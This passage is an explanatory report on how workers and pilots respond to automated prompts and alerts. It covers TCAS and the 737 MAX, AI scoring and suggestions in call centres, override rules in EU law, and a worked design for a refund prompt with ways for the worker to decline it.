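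Compliance rates depend heavily on how compliance is measured. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the TCAS cases, the crews knew what each instruction was and where it came from, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to work out why the nose kept moving down. A function called MCAS had activated when it shouldn't have and repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Both aircraft crashed, Lion Air's off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killing everyone on board.

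Boeing had not included MCAS in its training for pilots of the new aircraft. According to FLYING, the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise an MCAS fault as "runaway trim", a familiar failure in which that part of the tail moves by itself. The standard response is to switch off the electric motor that moves it. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could therefore stop it, but only if they recognised the fault as runaway trim. The second crew may have known more than the first, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash.

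Several alerts made the diagnosis harder. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions on Boeing 737* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" on the Ethiopian flight. Even if each alarm was useful on its own, the pilots had to decide which to deal with first while the aircraft kept pitching down.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's assumptions about how crews would react. The NTSB's chairman said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. The NTSB made seven recommendations and stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. This approach helps limit hindsight, because investigators ask whether the designers' assumption was reasonable before asking whether the pilots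 made a mistake.

The FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB wanted manufacturers to account for all the alerts a failure could set off, and wanted better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors instead of relying on one, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilot's control column. The FAA also required new training before pilots flew the aircraft again. These changes make a false activation less likely and make it less urgent for pilots to diagnose one correctly.

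### Reasons taught in advance

A pilot has no time to read a reason when a TCAS advisory sounds, and the BFU argues that the pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does. In every encounter between two equipped aircraft, the main reason to obey is that the other crew is probably hearing the opposite instruction. Because this reason stays the same, instructors can teach it in advance.

The reason for following TCAS is worth teaching along with the rule, because a pilot who has learned only "obey TCAS" might treat a controller's direct order, or a clear view of the other aircraft, as an exception. A pilot who also understands how TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft knows that neither the order nor the view reveals what the other crew is about to do. But the accident reports can't show that this understanding would have changed either crew's decision.

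Putting the reason in a manual was not enough to make crews follow advisories. Flight 907's manual warned that TCAS might be coordinating with the other aircraft, and the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. Practice may help more. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev's crew had only had lessons and training in a parked aircraft. This comparison is weak evidence, because no controller told the Boeing's crew to do the opposite of what their advisory required.

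Pritchett and Fleming found that a training programme was effective, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. But *TCAS RA Survey* found that, in existing training, pilots practise some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time.

The response can also be automated. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow the advisory through the autopilot or guidance on their displays. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may need to understand an unusual manoeuvre even when they don't have to fly it themselves.

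Most prompts in offices and hospitals need to show some of their reason on the screen, because the reason differs from case to case. A call-centre worker can learn in training why the company prefers discounts to refunds, but the prompt has to show whether a particular customer's bill contains a duplicate charge.

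## What workers say about automated guidance

Cockpit recorders preserve what a crew said about an instruction they doubted. Call centres also record their workers, but mainly to check and score them, so anyone who wants to know what the workers think of the software has to ask them directly.

### Automated scores in UK call centres

In November 2025, researchers surveyed more than 700 workers at UK call centres in telecoms and finance, and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. Their article for Social Europe, an online publication, reports that employers constantly recorded 81.3% of the workers, typically with "sentiment analysis", software that judges the mood of a conversation. Some workers said their performance scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. The union representatives said sentiment measures could affect up to 40% of variable pay.

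Managers and software developers typically told workers that the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many of the representatives doubted this and suspected that the software also judged tone, and that it might penalise some accents or put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. The article doesn't establish whether they were right. Workers who can't see the criteria can't find out either, and they don't know what to change. Many managers also seemed to have only a limited understanding of the scoring.

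In some call centres, workers could ask a manager to review a badly scored call. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and managers could correct mistakes. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the difference, and employers who allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways.

The Co-op, a British retail and services group, is a recent example of the same kind of scoring. In October 2026, N1's *Promatraju vas. Bilježe apsolutno svaku riječ* ("They're watching you. They record absolutely every word") retold a Guardian investigation into the group's legal services arm, which uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 elements of each call. Managers use the results to analyse how well staff are working. The system covers several dozen staff, who often speak to recently bereaved customers about wills and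 probate. One anonymous employee called the system dystopian and said it was different from a manager occasionally listening to a call.

The Co-op rejected the criticism, saying that the tool only supports staff, makes no decisions and helps customers receive consistent, empathetic advice. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle the workers' complaint, because a score can still affect a manager's decision. It would help to know whether managers listen to a call before acting on its score, and whether staff can challenge the result.

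The UK survey and the Co-op case both concern scores rather than prompts that appear during a call, but they are relevant to prompts because one product can produce both. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), a US research organisation, describes call-centre assistants that listen to conversations, monitor the worker's performance and suggest in real time what to say.

### When an optional prompt acts as an order

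In the opinion piece *When Contact Center AI Starts Working Against Agents*, Speare, an executive at a financial technology company, argues that prompts "become implicit commands" when the same system supplies figures that affect pay, promotion or discipline. He says ignoring a prompt then feels risky, even when the worker thinks it is wrong. He gives no evidence for this claim.

For example, suppose the refund prompt tells a worker to offer a discount, but she can see that the company charged the customer twice and a discount is the wrong answer. If she issues the refund, the software records a declined prompt, and her bonus may shrink. If she offers the discount, she protects her adherence rate, but the mistake hurts the customer and the company. A better explanation of the prompt won't help her, because she already knows the prompt is wrong.

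A penalty for declining prompts would discourage good overrides along with bad ones, and it would reduce accuracy most among operators with the best judgement. In the earlier table, the operator with some judgement became slightly more accurate by overriding only a fifth as many prompts. If the operator with better judgement did the same, accuracy would fall from 94.2% to 90.8%.

The best account of live prompts is *Drawing From Worker Insights to Chart a Better Path for Workplace AI* (Bell, 2022), from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The organisation's researchers used journals and interviews to study call-centre agents in India, warehouse staff in the US, and data annotators (people who label images and videos for machine learning) in sub-Saharan Africa. The Indian agents used software that detected keywords and offered solutions in pop-ups. It also assessed the agents'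 tone and volume, and might prompt them to speak more quietly or slow down.

According to Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, some employers told these agents to treat the software's prompts as suggestions, while others using the same kind of software expected agents to follow them closely, except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups recalled prompts they thought were wrong, but those who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the quality of their service. Some employers used the software's feedback only for coaching, which let agents put it in context and adopt what made sense. When employers used it to evaluate performance, that context was often missing and the results seemed more arbitrary.

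This supports part of Speare's claim, because it shows that an employer's policy can turn a suggestion into something close to an order. It doesn't isolate the effect of pay or scores, because the agents worked for different companies and, as the Partnership on AI points out, a company that generally gives staff little discretion is also likely to choose stricter software.

Rest of World, a news organisation, quoted a call-centre worker in the Philippines who said his AI "co-pilot" was helpful, "But I have to please the AI." He explained that his calls couldn't run beyond an average of five to seven minutes. His complaint was about speed, and he may have been free to ignore the AI's suggestions. But a strict time limit leaves workers less time to check prompts, so it could increase overreliance even if nobody tracks whether they follow them.

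### Evidence on prompts, scores and stress

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a US union, worked with Cornell and McMaster universities in 2023 to survey nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members. Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, presented the results to US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said automated feedback tools made their stress worse. Similar shares said the tools did not make their work fairer, easier or more interesting, and did not improve customer service.

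Some members described a worse problem than the one in Speare's argument. They said the scripts often recommended wrong solutions that might break company policy, so workers could face discipline for following a prompt. If the same employer also marks workers down for leaving the script, they can be penalized whether or not they follow it. Unlike a pilot with a collision-avoidance advisory, the worker may have no rule for which of the employer's conflicting instructions comes first.

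The union's evidence is limited because Salaam was arguing for stronger bargaining rights and limits on surveillance, and because union members may differ from other call-centre workers. But the survey also found that some tools improved job satisfaction, namely those that helped workers find product and customer information or helped with training.

Other research links monitoring in general with stress. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that US workers who reported more intensive electronic monitoring of their productivity also reported more anxiety, more injuries and more pressure to work faster than they felt was healthy or safe. This correlation may not be causal, because employers who push their staff hard may also monitor them more. In *Making call center jobs better*, a report for the CWA, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) concluded that call centres could reduce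 stress and burnout by using monitoring to develop workers' skills rather than to discipline them.

Vendors sell software that lets employers reward obedience. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a study of call-centre software, describes real-time performance ratings, financial incentives and points that workers collect during the day for behaving as the employer wants. An employer could use such features to reward workers for following prompts, but the existence of these features doesn't show how many employers do so.

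Penda Health's clinicians left far fewer alerts unresolved after managers began telling them how they ranked. They may have felt pressure to obey the alerts, but coaching began at the same time, so they may instead have learned to value them. At the US software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, bonuses usually depended on speed and on solving problems, and workers ignored most suggestions. This fits the idea that prompts stay optional when pay depends on results, although the study had no comparison group whose pay depended on adherence.

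A proper test would randomly assign workers to two groups, give both the same prompts, and count adherence towards the bonus in only one group. Reviewers would then judge which prompts had been wrong. If Speare is right, the workers whose bonus depended on adherence would follow more of the wrong prompts, including some they later said they had recognised as wrong. None of these studies ran such a test.

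### Prompts that workers ignore and prompts that get in the way

Workers sometimes ignore automated prompts. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 workers, including two team leaders, at a power company's call centre in China. The assistant transcribed calls, labelled customers' emotions and filled in forms. Most of the workers ignored the emotion labels. One said the software judged by volume and often mistook normal speech for a problem with someone's attitude. Workers also felt they could easily recognise a customer's mood themselves. Qin and colleagues don't report whether ignoring the labels affected anyone's score.

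The forms were harder to ignore because the design of the screen made declining difficult, with no need for a penalty. When a worker clicked on the address field, a window of suggestions opened, and the worker had to go through several steps and then add the details by hand. If the worker went back to correct a mistake, the same window opened again. The software also used the address to choose the power supply unit responsible, so accepting its default could send the job to the wrong place. One team leader said that trimming the assistant's draft notes could take longer than writing them from scratch.

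The workers were much more positive about the transcript. One used it to find an address that a customer had mentioned earlier, and said he couldn't do without it. When his headset failed and he could speak but not hear, he continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen.

This resembles what workers said elsewhere. The Indian agents valued extra information when making decisions, the worker in the Philippines found on-screen caller details helpful, and the American union's members liked tools that found information. In all four countries, workers seem to welcome software that supplies a fact they lack, and their complaints are mostly about software that judges their manner or advice they have to correct. That is encouraging for a refund prompt that shows the disputed charge, though the samples are small or selected, and three of the Chinese study's authors worked for the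 power company.

Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian hospital chain, also complained in 2025 that automated systems rated their tone of voice with patients, according to Antena 3's *Angajații din întreaga lume sunt monitorizați de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report. This is again a complaint about scoring. A nurse who has to clear a medication alert with a doctor faces a different problem, because the nurse may lack the authority to override the alert, however good the reason.

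### Why trust ratings are weak evidence

People can like a tool without using it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked online participants whether the fat content of pictured meals was above a given percentage. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 participants, 65 saw explanations with the advice. For half of the questions, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. For the other half, it showed four pictures of meals the AI had classed as similar.

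| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| **Average trust, out of 5** | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| **Correct answers when the AI was right** | 81% | 78% |
| **Correct answers when the AI was wrong** | 48% | 63% |

Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But they caught significantly more of its mistakes when it showed them pictures of similar meals. If the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, for example, the pictures of fries made the error easy to see. Choosing the design that users preferred would therefore have meant choosing the one with which they caught fewer mistakes.

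The choice mattered less for overall accuracy, which was about 73% with the ingredients and 74% with the similar meals (calculated from the table). Both are below the 75% that participants would have scored by accepting all of the advice. Buçinca and colleagues ran almost the same experiment again and got the same main results, but the participants were untrained people looking at pictures of food.

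People's preferences also changed with what the researchers asked them to do. In a separate experiment, 183 participants predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals. When 11 people did the original task while thinking aloud, eight of them preferred the similar meals too. Many said this version made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with its wrong advice more often. If an employer demonstrates a prompt in a meeting and asks workers to talk through it, they may therefore judge it differently than they would after a week of calls.

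Self-reports can still contain useful information. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which customer service agents rated both an AI assistant and their own work. Agents who ranked higher on performance generally rated themselves higher, so they had some idea of how well they were doing. Lower-ranked agents reported larger gains in speed from the assistant, which resembles the measured gains among less skilled workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. Neither result shows that the agents could tell which suggestions were wrong.

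### What only the workers can report

A rating of trust is a poor substitute for a test, but a worker's account can explain what a test or a log leaves out. If a worker follows a prompt she knows is wrong because she fears for her score, the log shows the same click as if the prompt had fooled her. The employer might then train her to spot bad advice, which she doesn't need. De-Arteaga and colleagues could infer from records that child-welfare screeners were using information beyond a faulty risk score, but only the screeners could say what that information was and what they wished they had known about the score. Staff at the fashion company told interviewers how they had talked themselves out of good recommendations, which no one could have learned from sales figures alone.

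Employers get such accounts only if workers have the time and feel safe enough to give them. In a statement from the Communications Workers of America, former call-centre worker Jessica Lindsey alleges that the outsourcing company Concentrix dismissed her for speaking to Bloomberg about AI at work. The union said it was filing charges against the company. Whatever the outcome, workers who hear of such a case may keep quiet, and those who speak may be the ones with the strongest complaints or the least to lose.

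The data annotators in the Partnership on AI's study had a better arrangement. Their company asked them to test its new software and report problems. During this time, the company set no strict targets for their ordinary work but still let them earn bonuses for speed and accuracy, so reporting a fault didn't mean giving up the chance of extra pay.

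## Design rules, legal duties and a worked prompt

The data annotators could report faults without losing pay because their employer chose to allow it. As of December 2026, none of the rules below gives an ordinary call-centre worker the right to decline a prompt. Voluntary guidelines recommend making prompts easy to decline, and the laws that mention overriding mostly protect people other than the worker.

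### Voluntary guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and Vorvoreanu, 2019) sets out 18 design rules for Microsoft. Three apply directly to prompts. Users should be able to easily dismiss or ignore unwanted help and correct the system when it is wrong, and they should be able to find out why it acted as it did. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* begins with two others: to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.

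The address window at the Chinese power company broke the first two of these rules because it was hard to close and it reopened after a correction. By contrast, the *AI Design Pattern Catalog* lists Google Photos as an example of easy correction because users can change a wrong classification.

Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to check 20 products against the guidelines. The study tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether users made better decisions as a result. The guidelines are voluntary, and a call-centre vendor that adopted them would still have to decide how much of the reason for a prompt to show and when.

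Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, dealt with what happens after an override. They worked under contract to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, though the result is not the agency's official position. They collected override reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from hospitals and software companies, then sorted them into six groups:

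- The advice does not apply to this patient.
- It came at the wrong time or to the wrong person.
- The recipient disagrees with the evidence behind it.
- The recipient is worried about the effect on the patient's health.
- It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values.
- It is impractical, for example because of the cost.

The scheme is meant for analysing overrides and comparing hospitals. Boxwala and colleagues warn that the group names are unsuitable for an on-screen menu, and they did not formally validate the scheme. They also keep "patient refuses" outside the main groups because it doesn't explain why the patient refused. The scheme is voluntary and covers only health advice, but the groups transfer easily to a refund prompt.

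### A reason the clinician can check

US law gives medical software companies an incentive to show the reasons for their software's recommendations. Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition for this exclusion is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the recommendation. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the conditions.

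According to an article in the National Law Review, the software should give clinicians the relevant facts about the patient and tell them what is unknown. Another of its articles notes that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. This is sensible, since a clinician with only seconds to act can't review much.

A developer whose software fails the condition can still go through device regulation, so the condition is not a general duty to explain. The condition also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, even though clinicians may rarely do it.

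The exemption matters to developers of medical software for the US market and doesn't apply to call centres. But the FDA's condition suggests a useful way to test a refund prompt, by asking whether the worker could decide from the facts on the screen without the recommendation.

### Overriding under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case. The design must also enable those people to understand the system's limits and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much.

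These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before they were due to start. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

A prompt that only recommends a discount is probably outside the high-risk category. The employment examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) focus on tools that allocate work, set pay, assess performance or monitor behaviour, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, says that routine tools with little impact can fall outside the high-risk category.

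But if the same product scores workers on how often they follow its prompts, the scoring would probably be high-risk. Having a manager confirm each score would not by itself change this, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The Act exempts some lower-risk uses, but Faegre Drinker notes that an employer can't rely on the exemption for software that profiles people, for example by evaluating their work performance.

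Even then, Article 14 would give the power to override to whoever oversees the scoring, probably a manager. The manager could reject an unfair score, but the worker with the refund prompt would gain no right to decline the next one.

The company in the example also bills in pounds. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act covers employers based outside the EU only if the software's output is used in the EU.

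Aircraft come under separate rules. The 2026 changes also amended the EU's civil aviation regulation, and this affects how the EU regulates AI inside an aircraft, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed that a company seeking approval for an AI system should decide which explanations the crew needs and when to show them, taking account of how urgent the situation is. Crews could also ask for more detail. These proposals are guidance for companies that want EASA's approval, so they aren't meant for call-centre vendors.

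### Protection for people who override decisions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, goes further than the AI Act in one respect. When people appointed by a platform to oversee its automated systems override a decision, such as a manager reversing the suspension of a driver's account, the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment. Article 10 requires the platform to give them the training and authority to override decisions.

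A worker who declines a prompt is not in that position. The directive does give platform workers other rights that could help:

- They can ask for an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affects them, such as a cut in pay. They can also ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.
- The platform may not punish them for making a complaint.
- It may not use automated monitoring in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers.
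- It may not process data about their emotional state, which would probably rule out scoring the mood of a worker's voice.

A worker who lost a bonus for declining prompts could demand the reason for the decision and challenge it. National authorities and courts decide whether scoring workers for following prompts counts as undue pressure.

Most call-centre workers are probably outside the directive, because it covers work organised through a "digital labour platform". Such a platform provides a service at least partly online at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals, and uses automated monitoring or decisions. A company that sends customers' calls to freelancers at home through an app might qualify. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) argues that many companies outside the gig economy could fall within the definition, but it is doubtful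 that an ordinary employer with its own call centre would.

The directive also depends on national laws, which governments had to pass by 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries that had done so. Only four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). Platform workers in most of the EU therefore can't yet rely on national laws for these protections.

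### What AI companies ask of their models

Call-centre software often runs on a language model from another company, so that company's policies can affect the prompts. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies want a model to raise its concerns about a user's choice and then respect the decision if it is the user's to make. In the case of the refund prompt, the assistant could say once that the policy favours a discount and then help the worker issue the refund.

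Both documents also rank instructions. OpenAI generally prioritizes the instructions of the business that builds the product over those of the person using it. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, but it doesn't have to say why. A manager's unexplained instruction to offer discounts first could therefore shape a prompt without the worker knowing. These documents don't bind employers, so an employer that wants its workers to see the real reason has to include it in the prompt.

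### The refund prompt in full

The simple refund prompt gave a fact and a rule, but both could be true even when the discount was wrong. The version below assumes that the customer is asking for a refund of a £40 charge and that the software can read her bill. The details are invented.

| Part | What the worker sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity and action** | Suggestion: offer 20% off the next three bills. | Judgement |
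| **Trigger fact** | Customer said: "I want my £40 back." March bill: one £40 charge, engineer visit, 4 March. | Evidence |
| **Rule and source** | Policy 4.2 (3 November 2026): offer a discount before refunding a correct charge. | Judgement |
| **Not checked** | Her other accounts; whether the visit took place. | Judgement |

The trigger fact has the most support. It quotes the software's transcript, so the worker can spot errors in it. It also shows the line of the bill, because people often don't open evidence behind a link. But no study has tested this exact display with call-centre workers.

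The rule needs a date and a source so that the worker can tell whether it is current and who can change it. It should be the rule that produced the prompt. If a manager has set the software to avoid refunds this month, this line should name that instruction instead of the general policy. The software should copy the rule from its own records rather than have a language model write a justification afterwards. Even if the rule is a bad one, copying it lets the worker object to the rule that was applied.

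The prompt includes a line about what the software did not check. The FDA has a similar interest in what is unknown, though its guidance doesn't apply here. The worker can also use the line to decide what to ask the customer. If the customer says the engineer never came, the charge is wrong and the policy no longer applies.

A standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would be useless here because it would be the same on every call. The designer should list at most two missing checks, and only ones that could change the recommendation. None of the experiments described earlier tested a line listing missing checks, so a company should try the prompt with and without it.

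"Suggestion" is the lowest of three levels, like "info" in HL7's standard. The company could keep "warning" for cases where a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, and "critical" for danger to a person. If every sales offer were labeled a warning, workers would have good reason to ignore warnings.

The prompt has 47 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. That is a long silence on a call. The recommendation and the trigger fact come first because together they take only about six seconds to read. The worker can read the rest while the customer is talking.

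The trigger matters as much as the wording. If the bill shows two identical charges, the software should recommend a refund from the start. A prompt that recommends the discount and mentions the duplicate charge underneath leaves the worker to correct a mistake the software could have avoided.

### When two prompts conflict

Suppose the retention software recommends the discount while the billing software has found a duplicate charge and recommends a refund. A company can decide in advance how to handle this:

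1. **Check whether the worker can do both.** "Confirm the caller's identity" and "offer a discount" only need putting in order.
2. **Check whether the systems agree on the facts.** If one record shows a single charge and another shows two, no ranking of aims can settle which is correct. The screen should show both records and send the worker to the billing team.
3. **Rank the instructions.** A legal duty comes first, then safety, then a commercial aim.
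4. **Show only the instruction that ranks highest**, with its reason, and keep the other in the log.
5. **Disclose a conflict that the ranking can't settle.** The screen should show both instructions, say that they conflict, name the person who will decide and give the worker something safe to do meanwhile.
6. **Send every conflict to the owners of both rules**, so that the same one doesn't recur.

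In the example, the company owes the customer a refund for the double charge, whereas the discount serves the commercial aim of keeping her. The worker therefore sees "Refund £40: March bill shows the same engineer visit twice." If two commercial aims conflict, such as keeping the customer and ending the call within seven minutes, the ranking doesn't determine which comes first. The worker might then tell the customer that a named supervisor will call back by 5 p.m., without committing the company to either aim.

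Putting the legal duty first is based on law, and the rest of the procedure is based mainly on judgement. The procedure ranks law above safety, and the two can appear to conflict in an emergency. Suppose a customer says he intends to kill himself, and one prompt tells the worker to call an ambulance while another forbids sharing his address. The legal duty doesn't conflict with safety here, because data protection law in the EU and the UK allows a company to share personal data to protect someone's life. The conflict comes from a company rule that left out this exception. The company should write such exceptions into its rules before any worker needs them.

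The evidence for showing a single instruction is indirect. Visible disagreement made people less willing to follow good advice in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment but not in Mishra and colleagues', and neither experiment compared a single ranked instruction with two conflicting ones. A worker who sees only one instruction may also not notice that the software has ranked the two wrongly. A small link would let a worker who doubts the instruction check the log.

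A supervisor may also give an instruction that isn't in the software. If the supervisor said that morning to refund any disputed charge, the worker needs to know in advance whether that overrides a prompt to offer a discount. Aviation ranks the software above the controller because two crews have to coordinate, but nobody on another call depends on this worker offering the discount. The supervisor may also know about a billing fault that isn't recorded in the software. It therefore seems reasonable for a supervisor's instruction to outrank a commercial prompt. The instruction should not outrank a legal duty, and the supervisor should enter it in the system so that the prompt stops appearing.

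### Four ways to decline

| Path | What the worker does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismiss once** | Closes the panel with one click and gives no reason | The panel stays closed for this call unless a new fact changes the recommendation |
| **Choose another action** | Takes the action, then picks a short reason | The software records both |
| **Escalate a hard stop** | Sends a request to a named supervisor | The supervisor answers within two minutes, or the request goes to a named deputy |
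| **Report a faulty rule** | Clicks "this rule is wrong"; a comment is optional | The rule's owner replies within five working days and can suspend the rule |

People should be able to dismiss a panel without giving a reason, because they may be closing it only because it covers something. This rule follows the Microsoft guideline and is otherwise a judgement. Evidence on compulsory or badly designed requests for reasons also favours it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Staff picked no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only confirms that someone overrode the alert. They typed a reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

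A menu of reasons should therefore be short, and each option should give the rule's owner useful information. The table adapts Boxwala and colleagues' six groups to the refund prompt.

| Group | Option on the worker's screen |
|---|---|
| **Does not apply** | The charge is wrong |
| **Wrong time or person** | Not yet: still checking |
| **Disagreement with the basis** | Supervisor or newer policy says otherwise |
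| **Concern about the outcome** | The offer would harm this customer |
| **Customer's preference** | Customer wants the money back |
| **Not practical** | The system won't apply the discount |

Prompts should include a "not yet" option because many overrides are delays. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times. In 650 of these overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. An employer that counted all 742 overrides as disagreement would misunderstand most of them. The alert had a separate "remind me next visit" button, which clinicians used 182 times, but no button for "in a few minutes".

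The refund prompt could quietly reappear after the worker has checked the bill, but it should do so only once, to avoid nagging. The worker should choose the reason after taking the action, so that the menu doesn't delay the customer. The software can detect that the worker issued a refund, so the worker needn't report it.

Hard stops should be rare in a call centre. One could apply to refunds above £500, which the company may not want a new worker to approve alone. The screen should name the supervisor on duty, because a request to "management" may wait in a shared inbox. If neither the supervisor nor the deputy answers within five minutes, the block can stay and a manager can call the customer back the next day, since the delay does little harm. A hospital would need a faster route and a different default, because a delay there can harm patients. The hard-stop trial that ended early is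 good evidence for having a way past a block, but the two- and five-minute limits are judgements.

The fourth path is needed because an override fixes only one call. If the discount prompt keeps appearing for customers who were charged for visits that never took place, someone has to change the rule. Hospital records support this path fairly well. Clinicians' comments exposed many broken alerts, whereas overrides in the intensive care study rarely led anyone to correct the allergy record. The system should automatically attach the prompt, its trigger and the relevant part of the transcript to each report. Requiring a written account would probably discourage reports, as it may have done among the health workers in Nigeria.

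### Who reads the records

The owner of each rule should read its overrides and fault reports every week. Someone outside the team that wrote the rules should also review a random sample of prompts, including ones that workers appeared to follow, and check what each worker did next. This can catch wrong advice that everyone accepted, which override records miss.

A random sample of 100 prompts is enough to notice a bad rule, though too small to compare two similar ones. If a reviewer finds that 10 of the 100 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

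Workers' representatives should see the totals for each rule. The model is the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to evaluate automated decisions at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives when they do. This recommendation is a judgement, since most call centres have no legal duty to share the totals.

The managers who set pay and bonuses should not see how often each worker declines prompts. No trial has tested this separation, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning and workers' accounts. A penalty for declining would discourage workers from rejecting prompts they believe are wrong, so the records would no longer help the company find bad rules. For employers covered by the AI Act, using the records to evaluate workers could also bring the software into the high-risk category from December 2027.

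The best evidence for the other side comes from Penda Health, where errors fell after managers began both coaching clinicians and ranking them on unresolved alerts. A company could coach workers without ranking them by privately showing them a few reviewed cases, including some in which overriding the prompt was right.

An employer also needs to be able to catch a worker who refunds friends. It can audit a sample of all refunds, whether or not a prompt recommended them. This would also catch dishonest refunds issued when no prompt appeared, which would not appear in a record of overrides.
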